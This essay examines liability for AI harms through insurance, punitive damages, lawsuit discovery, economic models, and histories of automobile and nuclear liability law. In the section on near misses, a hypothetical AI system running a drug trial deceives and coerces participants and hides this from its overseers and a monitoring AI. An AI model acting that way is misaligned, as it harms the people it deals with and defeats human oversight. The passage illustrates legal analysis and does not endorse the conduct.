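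A large enough catastrophe would leave any developer unable to pay the damages it owed, and a statute that raised those damages would not change this, whether it was passed early or late. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with their models' dangerous capabilities. A developer would then pay for the risk as soon as it deployed a model, and a cautious insurer would have to agree to the deployment. The requirement could work only from the day it took effect, since nobody can insure a release after it has caused a disaster. Delaying an insurance requirement would therefore lose as much protection as delaying a licensing requirement.

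### Charging for near misses

Weil's main answer to uninsurable harm is to make developers pay punitive damages for catastrophes that almost happened. Courts award these damages on top of compensation to punish and deter.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

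0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each of the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

This sum makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to occur and lead to a lawsuit. If only half of equally dangerous deployments led to such a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion, so the award would have to double to $4 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if such near misses are unlikely. It could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did little to prevent catastrophes. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

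Weil also concedes that courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which most plaintiffs in AI cases could not prove, and that courts are reluctant to let these damages greatly exceed compensation. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil argues that state courts have the power to extend punitive damages to ordinary negligence and strict liability, and that legislatures could do the same. The ratio may be harder to fix, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and an ordinary statute cannot override that.

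The damages also depend on the jury's estimate of 0.2%. Each plaintiff would receive $2 million if the jury had chosen 0.02%, and $200 million if it had chosen 2%. Weil calls the estimate a formidable challenge, but replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar one, and that a jury has at least seen how the system failed. That is a fair comparison with regulators, who must guess earlier, but it doesn't show that juries' estimates would be close enough for developers to predict what they owe. The threat of damages can guide a developer's precautions only if the developer can predict the amount.

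Punitive damages are also poorly suited to late legislation. The *Landgraf* opinion warned that imposing them retroactively would raise a serious constitutional question. A legislature that wants developers to pay punitive damages for near misses needs to pass the law before those near misses happen.

### What lawsuits reveal

A lawsuit can supply some of the evidence that legislators are waiting for. Once an American case survives an early motion to dismiss, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, in a process called discovery. The freight company could find out whether the developer had seen its agent break into other systems during testing, who knew, and what a fix would have cost. Courts in Germany and France order much less disclosure, so lawsuits there reveal less. If the case reaches judgment, other developers can also learn from the written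 opinion what precautions a court expects.

But neither party has much reason to help outsiders learn from the case. The freight company wants its money, and the developer doesn't want its test results made public in court. They can settle confidentially, and a judge may already have ordered them to keep the documents confidential. A developer that faces many similar claims can settle the strong ones and fight the weak ones, which leaves legislators with a misleading set of published rulings. Customers may have agreed to private arbitration in their terms of service, although a third party such as the freight company has not.

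When a developer and its insurer settle a claim in secret, they still learn from it and may take better precautions, but the legislature learns nothing. Secret settlements therefore lower q, the chance that waiting will answer the legislature's question, even when the liability system is working well for the parties. Immunity is worse for both improving precautions and informing the legislature, because a judge dismisses the claim before discovery begins.

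A legislature can reduce secrecy about claims without changing who pays for harm. Under the TREAD Act, which Congress passed in 2000, car makers must report death and injury claims to the federal road safety regulator. A similar duty for AI developers would give legislators a record of claims that never reach a courtroom.

### Whether a developer wants to know

Much of the evidence about AI risk has to come from developers before anyone is injured, and economists disagree about whether liability encourages them to look for it. Suppose an agent has a one-in-four chance of having a flaw that carries a 10% risk of a $10 million accident. A repair costs $300,000. A strictly liable developer that doesn't know whether the flaw exists will skip the repair and accept an expected liability of $250,000. If it knew, it would repair the agent only if it was flawed, at an expected cost of $75,000. It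 would therefore pay up to $175,000 to find out, which is also what the information is worth to society because the developer bears all the costs.

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) derives this result for firms that can buy conclusive evidence at a fixed cost. The result also depends on the firm being able to pay damages. A developer with assets of $3 million or less would never gain from the repair, so it would have no use for the information. Weil adds that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new safety measures, because negligence law requires only well-established ones.

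*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) finds almost the reverse. In its model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm, so more investigation makes successful development less likely. A regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. If anyone proves harm, the regulator can ban the product or allow it in return for a fine no larger than the firm's profit. Without proof, the regulator cannot impose a fine but may be able to ban the product as a precaution.

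When this later regulation is efficient, the firm does no investigating. If the product's expected harm is smaller than its value, the regulator leaves it on the market when there is no proof, so any evidence the firm finds can only lead to a fine or a ban. If expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is tolerable. Such evidence could keep the product on the market, but the firm would gain nothing from staying there, because in the model a regulator that cares only about consumers will investigate enough only if it can collect the firm's entire profit in fines.

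Governments can get firms to investigate harm by making later regulation less efficient. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a product is worth 2 to society and its expected harm is 1.65. The best available policy lets the regulator ban products without proof but keeps fines below the firm's profit, and the firm then spends 38% of its resources on investigating. When expected harm is 1.49 or less, the inefficiency outweighs the benefit of having the firm investigate, and the best policy leaves all the investigating to the regulator.

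The two models conflict because the firm pays under different conditions. In Shavell's model, it pays whenever harm occurs, so knowledge helps it avoid paying. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, it pays only when someone proves harm, its findings automatically become public, and it cannot make the product safer. Tort law has features of both. Damages follow an actual injury and developers can usually repair software, as Shavell's model requires. But as in the other model, plaintiffs need proof, and the developer's own records may supply it. Strict liability is closer to Shavell's model because the plaintiff does not have to show what the developer knew.

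### Optimistic developers

The effect of liability also depends on what developers believe about their own risks. In the freight example, if a developer thinks the $10 million accident has a 1% chance of happening and that testing would cut this to 0.2%, it expects testing to save only $80,000. It will not spend $200,000 on testing, even if it is rich and certain to be held liable.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles changed their policy conclusion after they added this problem to their model. Their 2023 paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that developers and society agree about the risk. In the model, a developer chooses how novel a system to build, and greater novelty makes the harm to others more uncertain. Regulatory approval alone does not stop the developer from building systems that are too risky. Liability alone works if the developer can pay for all the harm it causes.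 If its payments cannot exceed its revenue, it releases some systems too early, but requiring a trial on a small group of users brings the outcome close to the social optimum. In this version, the developer needs no official approval after the trial.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a later version, considers developers who are more optimistic than society. Liability for actual harm still works when developers and society agree, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little and releases systems that society would hold back. A tax could correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce the tax. In this version, the best policy is a limited trial, after which a regulator approves or withdraws the system. The paper compares such trials to Anthropic's voluntary restricted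 release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

The versions also differ on whether a trial solves the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a system earns $100 million, and after the trial there is still a 10% chance that it will do $2 billion of harm. Expected harm is $200 million, so society should withdraw it. But the developer can lose at most its $100 million of revenue, so it expects to pay $10 million and releases the system. This cannot happen in the 2023 version, because the trial reveals the harm exactly. A developer that knows damages will take all its revenue withdraws the system. In the 2026 version, some uncertainty remains after the trial, and capped liability fails even when everyone agrees about the risk. The 2026 assumption is more realistic for AI agents, whose behaviour can change with each new task and setting.

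The case for approval still depends on a judgement about whose beliefs are right. The 2026 paper measures welfare by society's beliefs, so a developer's optimism counts as an error. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little.

### Benefits that the developer doesn't collect

A developer can also be too cautious. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018, revised 2021), Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani study a firm that pays for tests, decides whether to launch a product, and keeps learning about it once it is on sale. The product is either good or bad, everyone sees the evidence, and the firm owes damages for as long as a bad product stays on the market.

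Suppose a good product is worth 100 a year to society, of which the firm earns 50. A bad product also earns the firm 50 but does 150 of harm to others, so society loses 100. If the firm must pay the full 150, it bears all of society's loss from a bad product but receives only half the gain from a good one. It therefore gives up on testing too soon and withdraws products too early. If damages are 100 instead, the firm gains 50 from a good product and loses 50 on a bad one, which is half of society's gain or loss in each case, so it withdraws products at the right time. It still tests too little, because it pays the whole cost of testing and receives half the benefit.

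Henry and colleagues conclude that full liability is best when the firm captures all the benefits of a good product, and that lower liability is best when some of the benefits go to others. If the benefits to others are large enough, the best policy is no liability, but only where an agency controls both launch and withdrawal. In their model, a firm that faces neither liability nor an agency launches at once and never withdraws. No agency in the United States has such powers over general-purpose AI, so the result does not support immunity from liability there.

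Lowering damages to compensate developers for benefits they cannot collect conflicts with the case for full strict liability. The disagreement is about who should pay for those benefits. Weil would have governments pay through grants, tax credits or prizes, and reserve liability for harm. This is better targeted if governments provide the subsidies. If they don't, lower damages may be a reasonable second best, though they also reward dangerous systems.

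### Learning before release or after it

The models also disagree about where evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that learns about a technology's dangers over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated businesses adopt it at the wrong rate when they don't bear all the damage they cause.

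Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, attributes the case for delay to that model's assumption that evidence arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans instead assumes that people discover harm only through use. For example, a technology might bring benefits of 100 in each of two periods but do 300 of damage per period if it proves harmful. Without discounting, a society that could learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below one in three. If full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of one in two. At a 40% chance of harm, society expects to lose 20 in the first period and gain 60 in the second.

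If society cannot stop, full adoption at the same odds loses 20 in each period. Irreversibility restores much of the case for caution, although someone who is only slightly pessimistic might still allow a small release to see what happens.

Neither model includes courts, but the difference between them matters to a legislature that is waiting for lawsuits. Lawsuits produce evidence only after someone has been hurt, so such a legislature learns in the way Gans describes. Waiting for lawsuits is easier to defend for an agent that the developer can switch off than for an AI model whose weights anyone can copy. For an AI model that anyone can copy, tests before release are a better source of evidence, and liability alone may not lead to enough testing.

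A middle course is to release a system in stages. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers a bank that receives an AI model before criminals do. The bank searches its software for weaknesses and repairs them, while an attacker needs to find only one. Making the bank liable for breaches gives it a stronger reason to use its head start. But the attacker hurries when it expects repairs, so full liability can lead the bank to spend more on defence than the reduction in harm is worth. A longer head start calls for liability that is at least as high, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker still has no access. A government that gives banks more time to prepare therefore has no reason to reduce their liability in exchange. The developer's liability is a separate matter, because here the bank is liable for breaches.

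## Early automobile law: courts first, statutes later

American legislatures left liability for car accidents largely to the courts until the 1920s, and they did the same with liability for dangerous designs for much longer. The history is long enough to show how courts handled a new danger with ordinary tort law, and whether legislators learned anything by waiting.

### A man with a red flag

Britain acted early, but it wrote its safety rules for heavy steam engines that hauled loads along public roads. The Locomotive Act 1865 limited these engines to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the walking rule in 1878, but in 1881 an English court held that the Locomotive Acts covered a steam-powered tricycle. Parliament did not exempt light motor vehicles from these rules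 until 1896. By then, French and German firms were well ahead in making cars, though the Act is only one possible reason.

New York had a similar law that required someone to go at least an eighth of a mile ahead of a steam carriage. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a New York court declined to decide a case about a steam car on the basis of that law. The court reasoned that legislators had not had such cars in mind, and that a man so far ahead would not have met the plaintiffs' driver anyway. Judges can sometimes read an outdated rule narrowly, as this court did, but the English tricycle case shows that a legislature can't count on them to do so.

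### Frightened horses and borrowed cars

Many of the first American lawsuits over cars concerned horses that bolted at the sight of one. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905), an Indiana court held that a car's novelty and its tendency to frighten horses were no reason to ban it from the roads. In *Murphy v. Wait* (1905), a New York court warned that motorists who kept driving past a frightened horse might be liable for the harm. A detailed liability code based on these cases would have dealt largely with horses, which soon left the roads, but the general duty to drive with reasonable care remained useful.

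Other early rulings lasted longer than they should have. In September 1905 a car killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis in an Atlanta street where children were skating. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19, had no licence and had borrowed the car from the owner's son. The boy's mother, Rosa Lewis, sued the owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. She argued, among other things, that the law should treat cars like ferocious animals, whose owners were liable for the harm they did.

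In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), the Georgia Court of Appeals ruled that under common-law precedents only the driver, Pybus, was liable to Rosa Lewis. Georgia had not yet passed motoring regulations, as many other states had, and the court said that the precedents would govern until it did. It said the danger of automobiles lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". Pybus had already been convicted of involuntary manslaughter, but at 19 he was unlikely to have the $20,000 that Lewis was asking for.

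The anthropologist Jain (2004), in *Dangerous Instrumentality*, argues that judges were wrong to treat cars like horse-drawn carriages rather than like railways and steamboats, which faced stricter rules. Jain attributes this partly to wealthy motorists, who lobbied to reduce their own liability. But the common law had long made employers and owners answer only for people acting on their business, which is enough to explain *Lewis*. Motoring interests more plausibly influenced what happened afterwards.

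Courts often relied on a treatise in which the lawyer Xenophon Huddy argued that the car was not a dangerous machine. The first edition cited figures from 1905, when cars caused 5 of the 3,482 deaths reported to the Chicago coroner and railroads caused more than 70 times as many. Later editions dropped the figures but kept the conclusion. The Florida Supreme Court pointed this out in *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920) and cited newer figures, which showed that cars killed 420 people in the county that includes Chicago in 1919, twice as many as railroads did. Huddy's conclusion is an example of path dependence, in which an early choice continues to shape later ones after the reasons for it have gone.

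In the Florida case, a company's cashier injured L. J. Anderson while driving a company car on an errand for an acquaintance. The court held that a car in use was a "dangerous instrumentality", so its owner was liable for the negligence of anyone who drove it with the owner's consent. Anderson kept a $7,500 verdict. Victims still had to prove careless driving, so this was not strict liability for every accident, but the rule gave them someone to sue who could pay. A year earlier, in *Arkin v. Page* (1919), the Illinois Supreme Court had decided the opposite.

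Florida's courts were also slow to settle the rule. They narrowed it in 1925 and 1926, widened it in 1931 and extended it to car-rental companies in 1947. *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (Carpenter, 1952) found that no other state's courts had adopted the doctrine for cars. New York, California and several other states had reached much the same result by statute, while courts elsewhere had stretched the law of agency to make parents pay for accidents in the family car.

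Judges in automobile cases nearly always said they were applying the same rules as in the days of the horse and buggy. But Richard Nixon, the future president, found that a large and distinct body of car law had developed. He reported this in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation*, which he wrote as a law student in the 1930s. Thirty-one years before Nixon's paper, another writer had covered every reported case on drivers' liability in four pages.

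### Suing the manufacturer

In the early 1900s, a manufacturer was generally liable for carelessness only to whoever had bought the product from it, with exceptions for poisons, explosives and the like. Car makers sold to dealers, so a motorist hurt by a badly made car usually had no claim against the manufacturer.

Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals upheld his claim. It held that a manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without further tests. Buick thought it had a duty to protect only the dealer,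 but Judge Benjamin Cardozo noted that the dealer was almost certain not to use the car.

The ruling needed no statute and was general enough to cover products not yet invented. But it bound only New York's courts, and the highest court of Massachusetts did not adopt the rule until 1946. Cardozo also left open whether the wheel's manufacturer could be liable. Courts will face a similar question when one company builds another's AI model into an agent.

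*MacPherson* involved a car that failed. Half a century passed before a federal appeals court squarely addressed cars that worked as designed but made a crash worse. In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in, because collisions were not part of a car's intended use. The trial judge agreed and said any such standard was for the legislature to set. Another federal appeals court had taken the same position in 1966.

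In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. Crashes were foreseeable, since by one estimate between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some point in an accident that injured or killed someone. The manufacturer was therefore liable for the additional harm that a careless design caused. If a crash would have done $20,000 of injury in a reasonably designed car but did $100,000 in the carelessly designed one, the manufacturer would owe $80,000.

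Lawsuits had already put pressure on carmakers to change their designs. General Motors faced more than 150 of them within two years of launching the 1961 Pontiac Tempest, whose front underside caught on railway tracks and manhole covers. The lawyer Harry Philo credits the accidents with forcing a redesign. By June 1965, at least 160 major suits over the Corvair's rear suspension were pending. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* brought the Corvair to the public's attention later that year.

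In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which set up a process for issuing federal safety standards. General Motors argued in *Larsen* that design requirements should come from this process. The court pointed to a clause in the Act under which compliance with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The clause is still in the U.S. Code, but it does not preserve every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraints.

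Drivers and passengers gained more from these changes than people outside the car did. In 1963 a federal court in Texas had rejected a claim for a child who cycled into the tail fins of a parked Dodge. Jain finds that pedestrians and cyclists remained unable to make manufacturers pay for exterior designs that worsened their injuries. The freight company is in a similar position to the child, because neither had a prior relationship with the company whose product harmed them.

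### Drivers who could not pay

By the 1920s it was clear that many careless drivers had no insurance and too little money to pay a court judgment, so a better definition of negligence would not have helped their victims. In 1925 Connecticut passed a law requiring drivers who had caused a serious accident to show that they could pay for future accidents. Many states copied this approach, although it did nothing for the victims of the first accident.

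Massachusetts went further, and from January 1927 required anyone registering a car to have liability insurance that covered at least $5,000 for one person's injuries and $10,000 for one accident. Insurers opposed compulsory cover, partly because they expected to have to insure bad drivers at premiums that politicians would hold down. No other state followed until New York in 1956. Britain required insurance for injuries to third parties from 1931, and built on that system when it legislated for self-driving cars in 2018.

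A committee based at Columbia University published the most thorough study of the problem in 1932. It examined several thousand accidents and found that victims or their families received some payment in more than 80% of cases when the driver had insurance, but in fewer than 30% when the driver did not. The committee proposed replacing negligence suits with a system modelled on workers' compensation, which Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, describes as an earlier legal response to technological change. Every car owner would carry insurance, and the insurer would pay for any injury the car caused, whoever was at fault. Payments would cover medical costs and lost wages on a fixed scale, but not pain.

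No state adopted the plan. The casualty insurers' association published a criticism by its own counsel within months, and many trial lawyers, whose income depended on the suits, also opposed it. They had serious arguments that paying every victim would raise premiums unless each payment was small, and that drivers might take less care if fault no longer mattered. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan adopted a similar scheme in 1946.

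American states returned to the idea of no-fault compensation in the 1970s. Under the Massachusetts law, in force from 1971, an injured person's own insurer paid up to $2,000 for medical bills and lost wages regardless of fault. Victims with less serious injuries lost the right to sue for pain and suffering. During the decade, more than a dozen other states passed laws restricting suits, and then the movement stalled. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes no-fault, counted ten states with mandatory systems in 1995, after four repeals since 1989.

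Researchers could measure the effect on drivers' incentives that had worried critics in 1932 once some states had no-fault laws and others did not. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised road deaths by about 6%. They also found that wider insurance coverage increased deaths, because insured drivers had less to lose. Even without liability, careless drivers risk injuring themselves, whereas AI developers are rarely injured by their own agents. Removing developers' liability could therefore weaken their precautions more than no-fault laws weakened drivers'.

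### Which delays produced knowledge

In 1913 the *New York World* complained about the car that "We make no effective laws against its misuse" (quoted in Shill 2021). Cars killed 7,525 Americans in 1918, about 35,000 in 1950 and 49,000 in 1965. Total deaths had reached 1.5 million by the end of 1965 and, more than fifty years later, about 3.5 million, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018).

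These totals overstate the harm from delay, because people also drove much more. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5.5 in 1966, before any federal standard took effect, as roads, brakes and drivers improved. The harm from delay includes only the deaths that an earlier law would have prevented. If federal standards had arrived in 1956, when a House subcommittee was already holding hearings on road accidents, and had cut the roughly 40,000 deaths a year by 10%, they would have saved up to 40,000 lives over the following decade. The actual number would have been lower because older cars would have stayed on the road.

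Courts and legislators learned the most from the early years of delay. Between 1900 and the mid-1920s, they found that horses were a temporary problem, that drivers had often borrowed the cars they crashed, and that many drivers could not pay damages. A compulsory insurance law in 1905 might still have done some good, but insurers would have had almost no accident records on which to base premiums.

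After 1932 the case for waiting was much weaker. The Columbia study had shown that insurance largely determined whether victims received anything, and Massachusetts had been running a compulsory scheme for five years. In terms of the earlier test for waiting, q was low and D was still growing. Other states could still learn from Massachusetts's disputes over premiums, which partly justifies a short delay but does not explain why New York took 24 years to act. Opposition from insurers is a better explanation.

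Insurers' resistance to reform also softened when their interests changed. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. John Goldberg's Jotwell review of Nora Freeman Engstrom's history *When Cars Crash* recounts how insurers stopped opposing a fairer rule, which reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, to weaken the campaign for no-fault. The threat of no-fault statutes thus improved the common law, though not every state passed one.

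Car design is a more mixed case. A General Motors vice-president told the House subcommittee in 1956 that untested safety features could expose drivers to new risks, which was a fair reason for caution. But inventors had been patenting devices to protect pedestrians since at least 1908, and the industry preferred to blame drivers. Judges said crash safety was a matter for the legislature, but Congress passed no general safety law until 1966.

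Lawsuits remained useful even after there was a regulator. Engstrom gives the example of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents' lawsuit uncovered an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the power steering, brakes and airbags. Some General Motors engineers had known about the defect, and the federal regulator had failed to act on data that pointed to a problem with the airbags.

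### Where the comparison with AI fails

The change from horses to cars was slow by the standards of software, though *Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2019) calls it surprisingly rapid. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and 9.2 million in 1920. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release in November 2022. Larsen waited four years after his crash for a ruling that only allowed his case to continue. In the same length of time after ChatGPT's release, companies went from selling chatbots to selling agents.

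That matters because Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, consider tort law the field most likely to govern harm from AI. A ruling on whether a developer tested a particular agent properly may be of little use by the time a court publishes it. However, developers can often correct a flaw in every copy they host within hours, while a car recall takes months and never reaches every car.

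A bigger difference between cars and AI is the size of a single accident. Car crashes are frequent, and each usually injures only a few people, so the Columbia investigators could study thousands of them and insurers could learn what to charge. Suppose 10,000 drivers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $10,000 accident. An insurer can expect about ten accidents and $100,000 in claims a year, and it will seldom have to pay more than $200,000. Now suppose 10,000 businesses use the same AI agent, and there is a 0.1% chance a year that a flaw in it costs each of them $10,000. The expected loss is still $100,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $100 million about one year in a thousand.

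That insurer could learn very little from years without claims. Even if the annual chance of the accident were 5%, ten years would pass without one about 60% of the time. A legislature that relied on the same record could easily mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. That mistake was much harder to make with cars once they were killing thousands of people a year.

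## Nuclear power: a temporary limit on liability

American insurers in the 1950s faced a risk much like that of one AI agent failing for thousands of businesses at once. A nuclear reactor would probably run for decades without a claim, but a single accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guaranteed some money for victims and capped what anyone would owe them. The Act was an early grant of partial immunity that Congress set to expire after ten years, but it now runs until the end of 2065.

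### Why Congress acted before there was an industry

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies own and run reactors. *Nuclear Power* (Green, 1973) recounts that fear of liability held the companies back. Insurers had no experience with reactors and could offer only $50 million to $65 million of cover, though even that was four times what any American industrial plant had been able to buy before. In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, but the estimate assumed combinations of bad luck that experts did not find credible.

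Companies refused to risk their survival on the experts being right. A Westinghouse vice-president told Congress that nobody could rule out "a great enough fool aided by a great enough conspiracy of circumstances". General Electric, one of the two main reactor suppliers, said it would leave the business unless Congress passed a law of this kind. The threat served the company's interests, but it was believable because profits from nuclear power were still distant and uncertain.

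Congress would have learned little by waiting for evidence if companies had built no reactors in the meantime. A rival bill could have produced the evidence another way, by having the government build and own several full-size demonstration plants at isolated sites. It passed the Senate in 1956 but failed in the House. Congress therefore chose the cap over public ownership as well as over delay.

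### Who pays after an accident

Under the 1957 Act, the operator of a large reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million. The federal government would pay the next $500 million. Nobody owed anything above $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven's estimate of property damage. The same cover protected the reactor's designers and suppliers, so victims could claim from the operator without working out which company was at fault.

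Payments shared among reactor operators have since replaced the government's layer. The current amounts appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every large reactor in the country contributes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide

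$0.5 billion + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the shared payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on the industry's liability. Operators pay their shares only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Above the cap, Congress decides whether victims receive more money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from.

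At first, state tort law determined whether a victim had a valid claim. In 1966 Congress made operators waive most of their defences for any accident that regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims of such an accident need to prove only their loss and its cause, which amounts to strict liability up to the cap.

Sharing the cost weakens each operator's incentive to be careful. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and each of the 95 reactors would contribute $100 million. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. But the arrangement also gives operators a reason to watch one another, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

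### What Three Mile Island tested

The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unused money, which some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

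Insurers eventually paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress, divides this into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The Commission had decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so operators kept their usual defences.

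Three Mile Island therefore showed that the first layer could pay for an evacuation quickly. It did not test the rest of the scheme, because no American accident has exhausted the first layer.

The accident also bears on whether a cap makes operators careless. A federal trial court struck down the cap in 1977, partly because it thought the cap would have that effect. The Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger wrote that operators still had to pass a rigorous licensing process, and that an accident might bankrupt the utility anyway. Three Mile Island supported the point about bankruptcy a year later, since cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid out for liability.

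### A ten-year law that lasts until 2065

The table lists the renewals for power reactors, with the most that each reactor could have to contribute after an accident, before any surcharge.

| Renewed in | New expiry | Maximum contribution per reactor |
|---|---|---:|
| 1965 | 1977 | None |
| 1975 | 1987 | $5 million |
| 1988 | 2002 | $63 million |
| 2003 | End of 2003 | Unchanged |
| 2005 | 2025 | $95.8 million |
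| 2024 | End of 2065 | About $158 million, after inflation adjustments |

In 1965, Congress had little experience of operating reactors to draw on. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, had begun updating the Brookhaven study and found that larger reactors could do more damage. It told Congress this in a letter but kept the working papers from the public until 1973.

By 1975 there were enough reactors for operators to insure one another, so Congress phased out the government's share of the coverage. That share ended in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. Eighty contributions of $5 million each, plus $160 million of private insurance, then matched the old limit of $560 million. The evidence on safety was weaker. *Accidents and Bookies*, a comment on the 1977 ruling, notes that the renewed law drew support from the Rasmussen report, a government-sponsored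 study that forecast 92 deaths and $1.7 billion of damage from a major accident at a small plant. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary and said the study's overall risk estimate was unreliable.

Congress responded most clearly to events in the 1988 renewal. After Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, it raised the cap about tenfold, from roughly $715 million to more than $7 billion. It also set up a commission to study how to compensate victims of an accident whose damages exceeded the cap. In 2005 Congress mostly adjusted the amounts for inflation.

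Congress made the least use of new evidence in the latest renewal. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion. They also collected American plant owners' estimates of what their most extreme accidents would cost beyond the plant, which ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The draft recommended renewing the Act for ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it as old plants closed and new designs arrived. Congress instead extended it by forty years, in an appropriations act that funded much of the government.

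Congress never seriously tested the original claim that companies would not build reactors without a cap. It heard industry witnesses repeat the claim at each renewal, and the Supreme Court relied on the same kind of testimony in 1978. Other countries' experience offered a better test. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a favourable account written for a group of nuclear contractors, acknowledges that Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland impose unlimited nuclear liability. All four built nuclear industries, though under different systems of ownership and public support. Unlimited liability did not guarantee enough money, however, and Japan's government had to step in financially after Fukushima.

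### What the cap is worth to the industry

The cap saves operators the cost of insuring against damage above it. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one reactor and h is the damage it would cause, the expected saving is p(h − cap). For a $100 billion accident and today's cap of $16.3 billion, that is about $84,000 per reactor a year if p is one in a million, and $8.4 million if p is one in ten thousand. Nobody knows p well enough to choose between those figures.

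Published estimates differ almost as widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums that operators paid for limited cover and put the subsidy at up to $33 million per reactor a year, in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected Dubin and Rothwell's reading of the insurance rules, which cut the estimate to about a tenth. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, rejected both estimates because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and set premiums accordingly. He thinks insurers know no more about those odds than anyone else.

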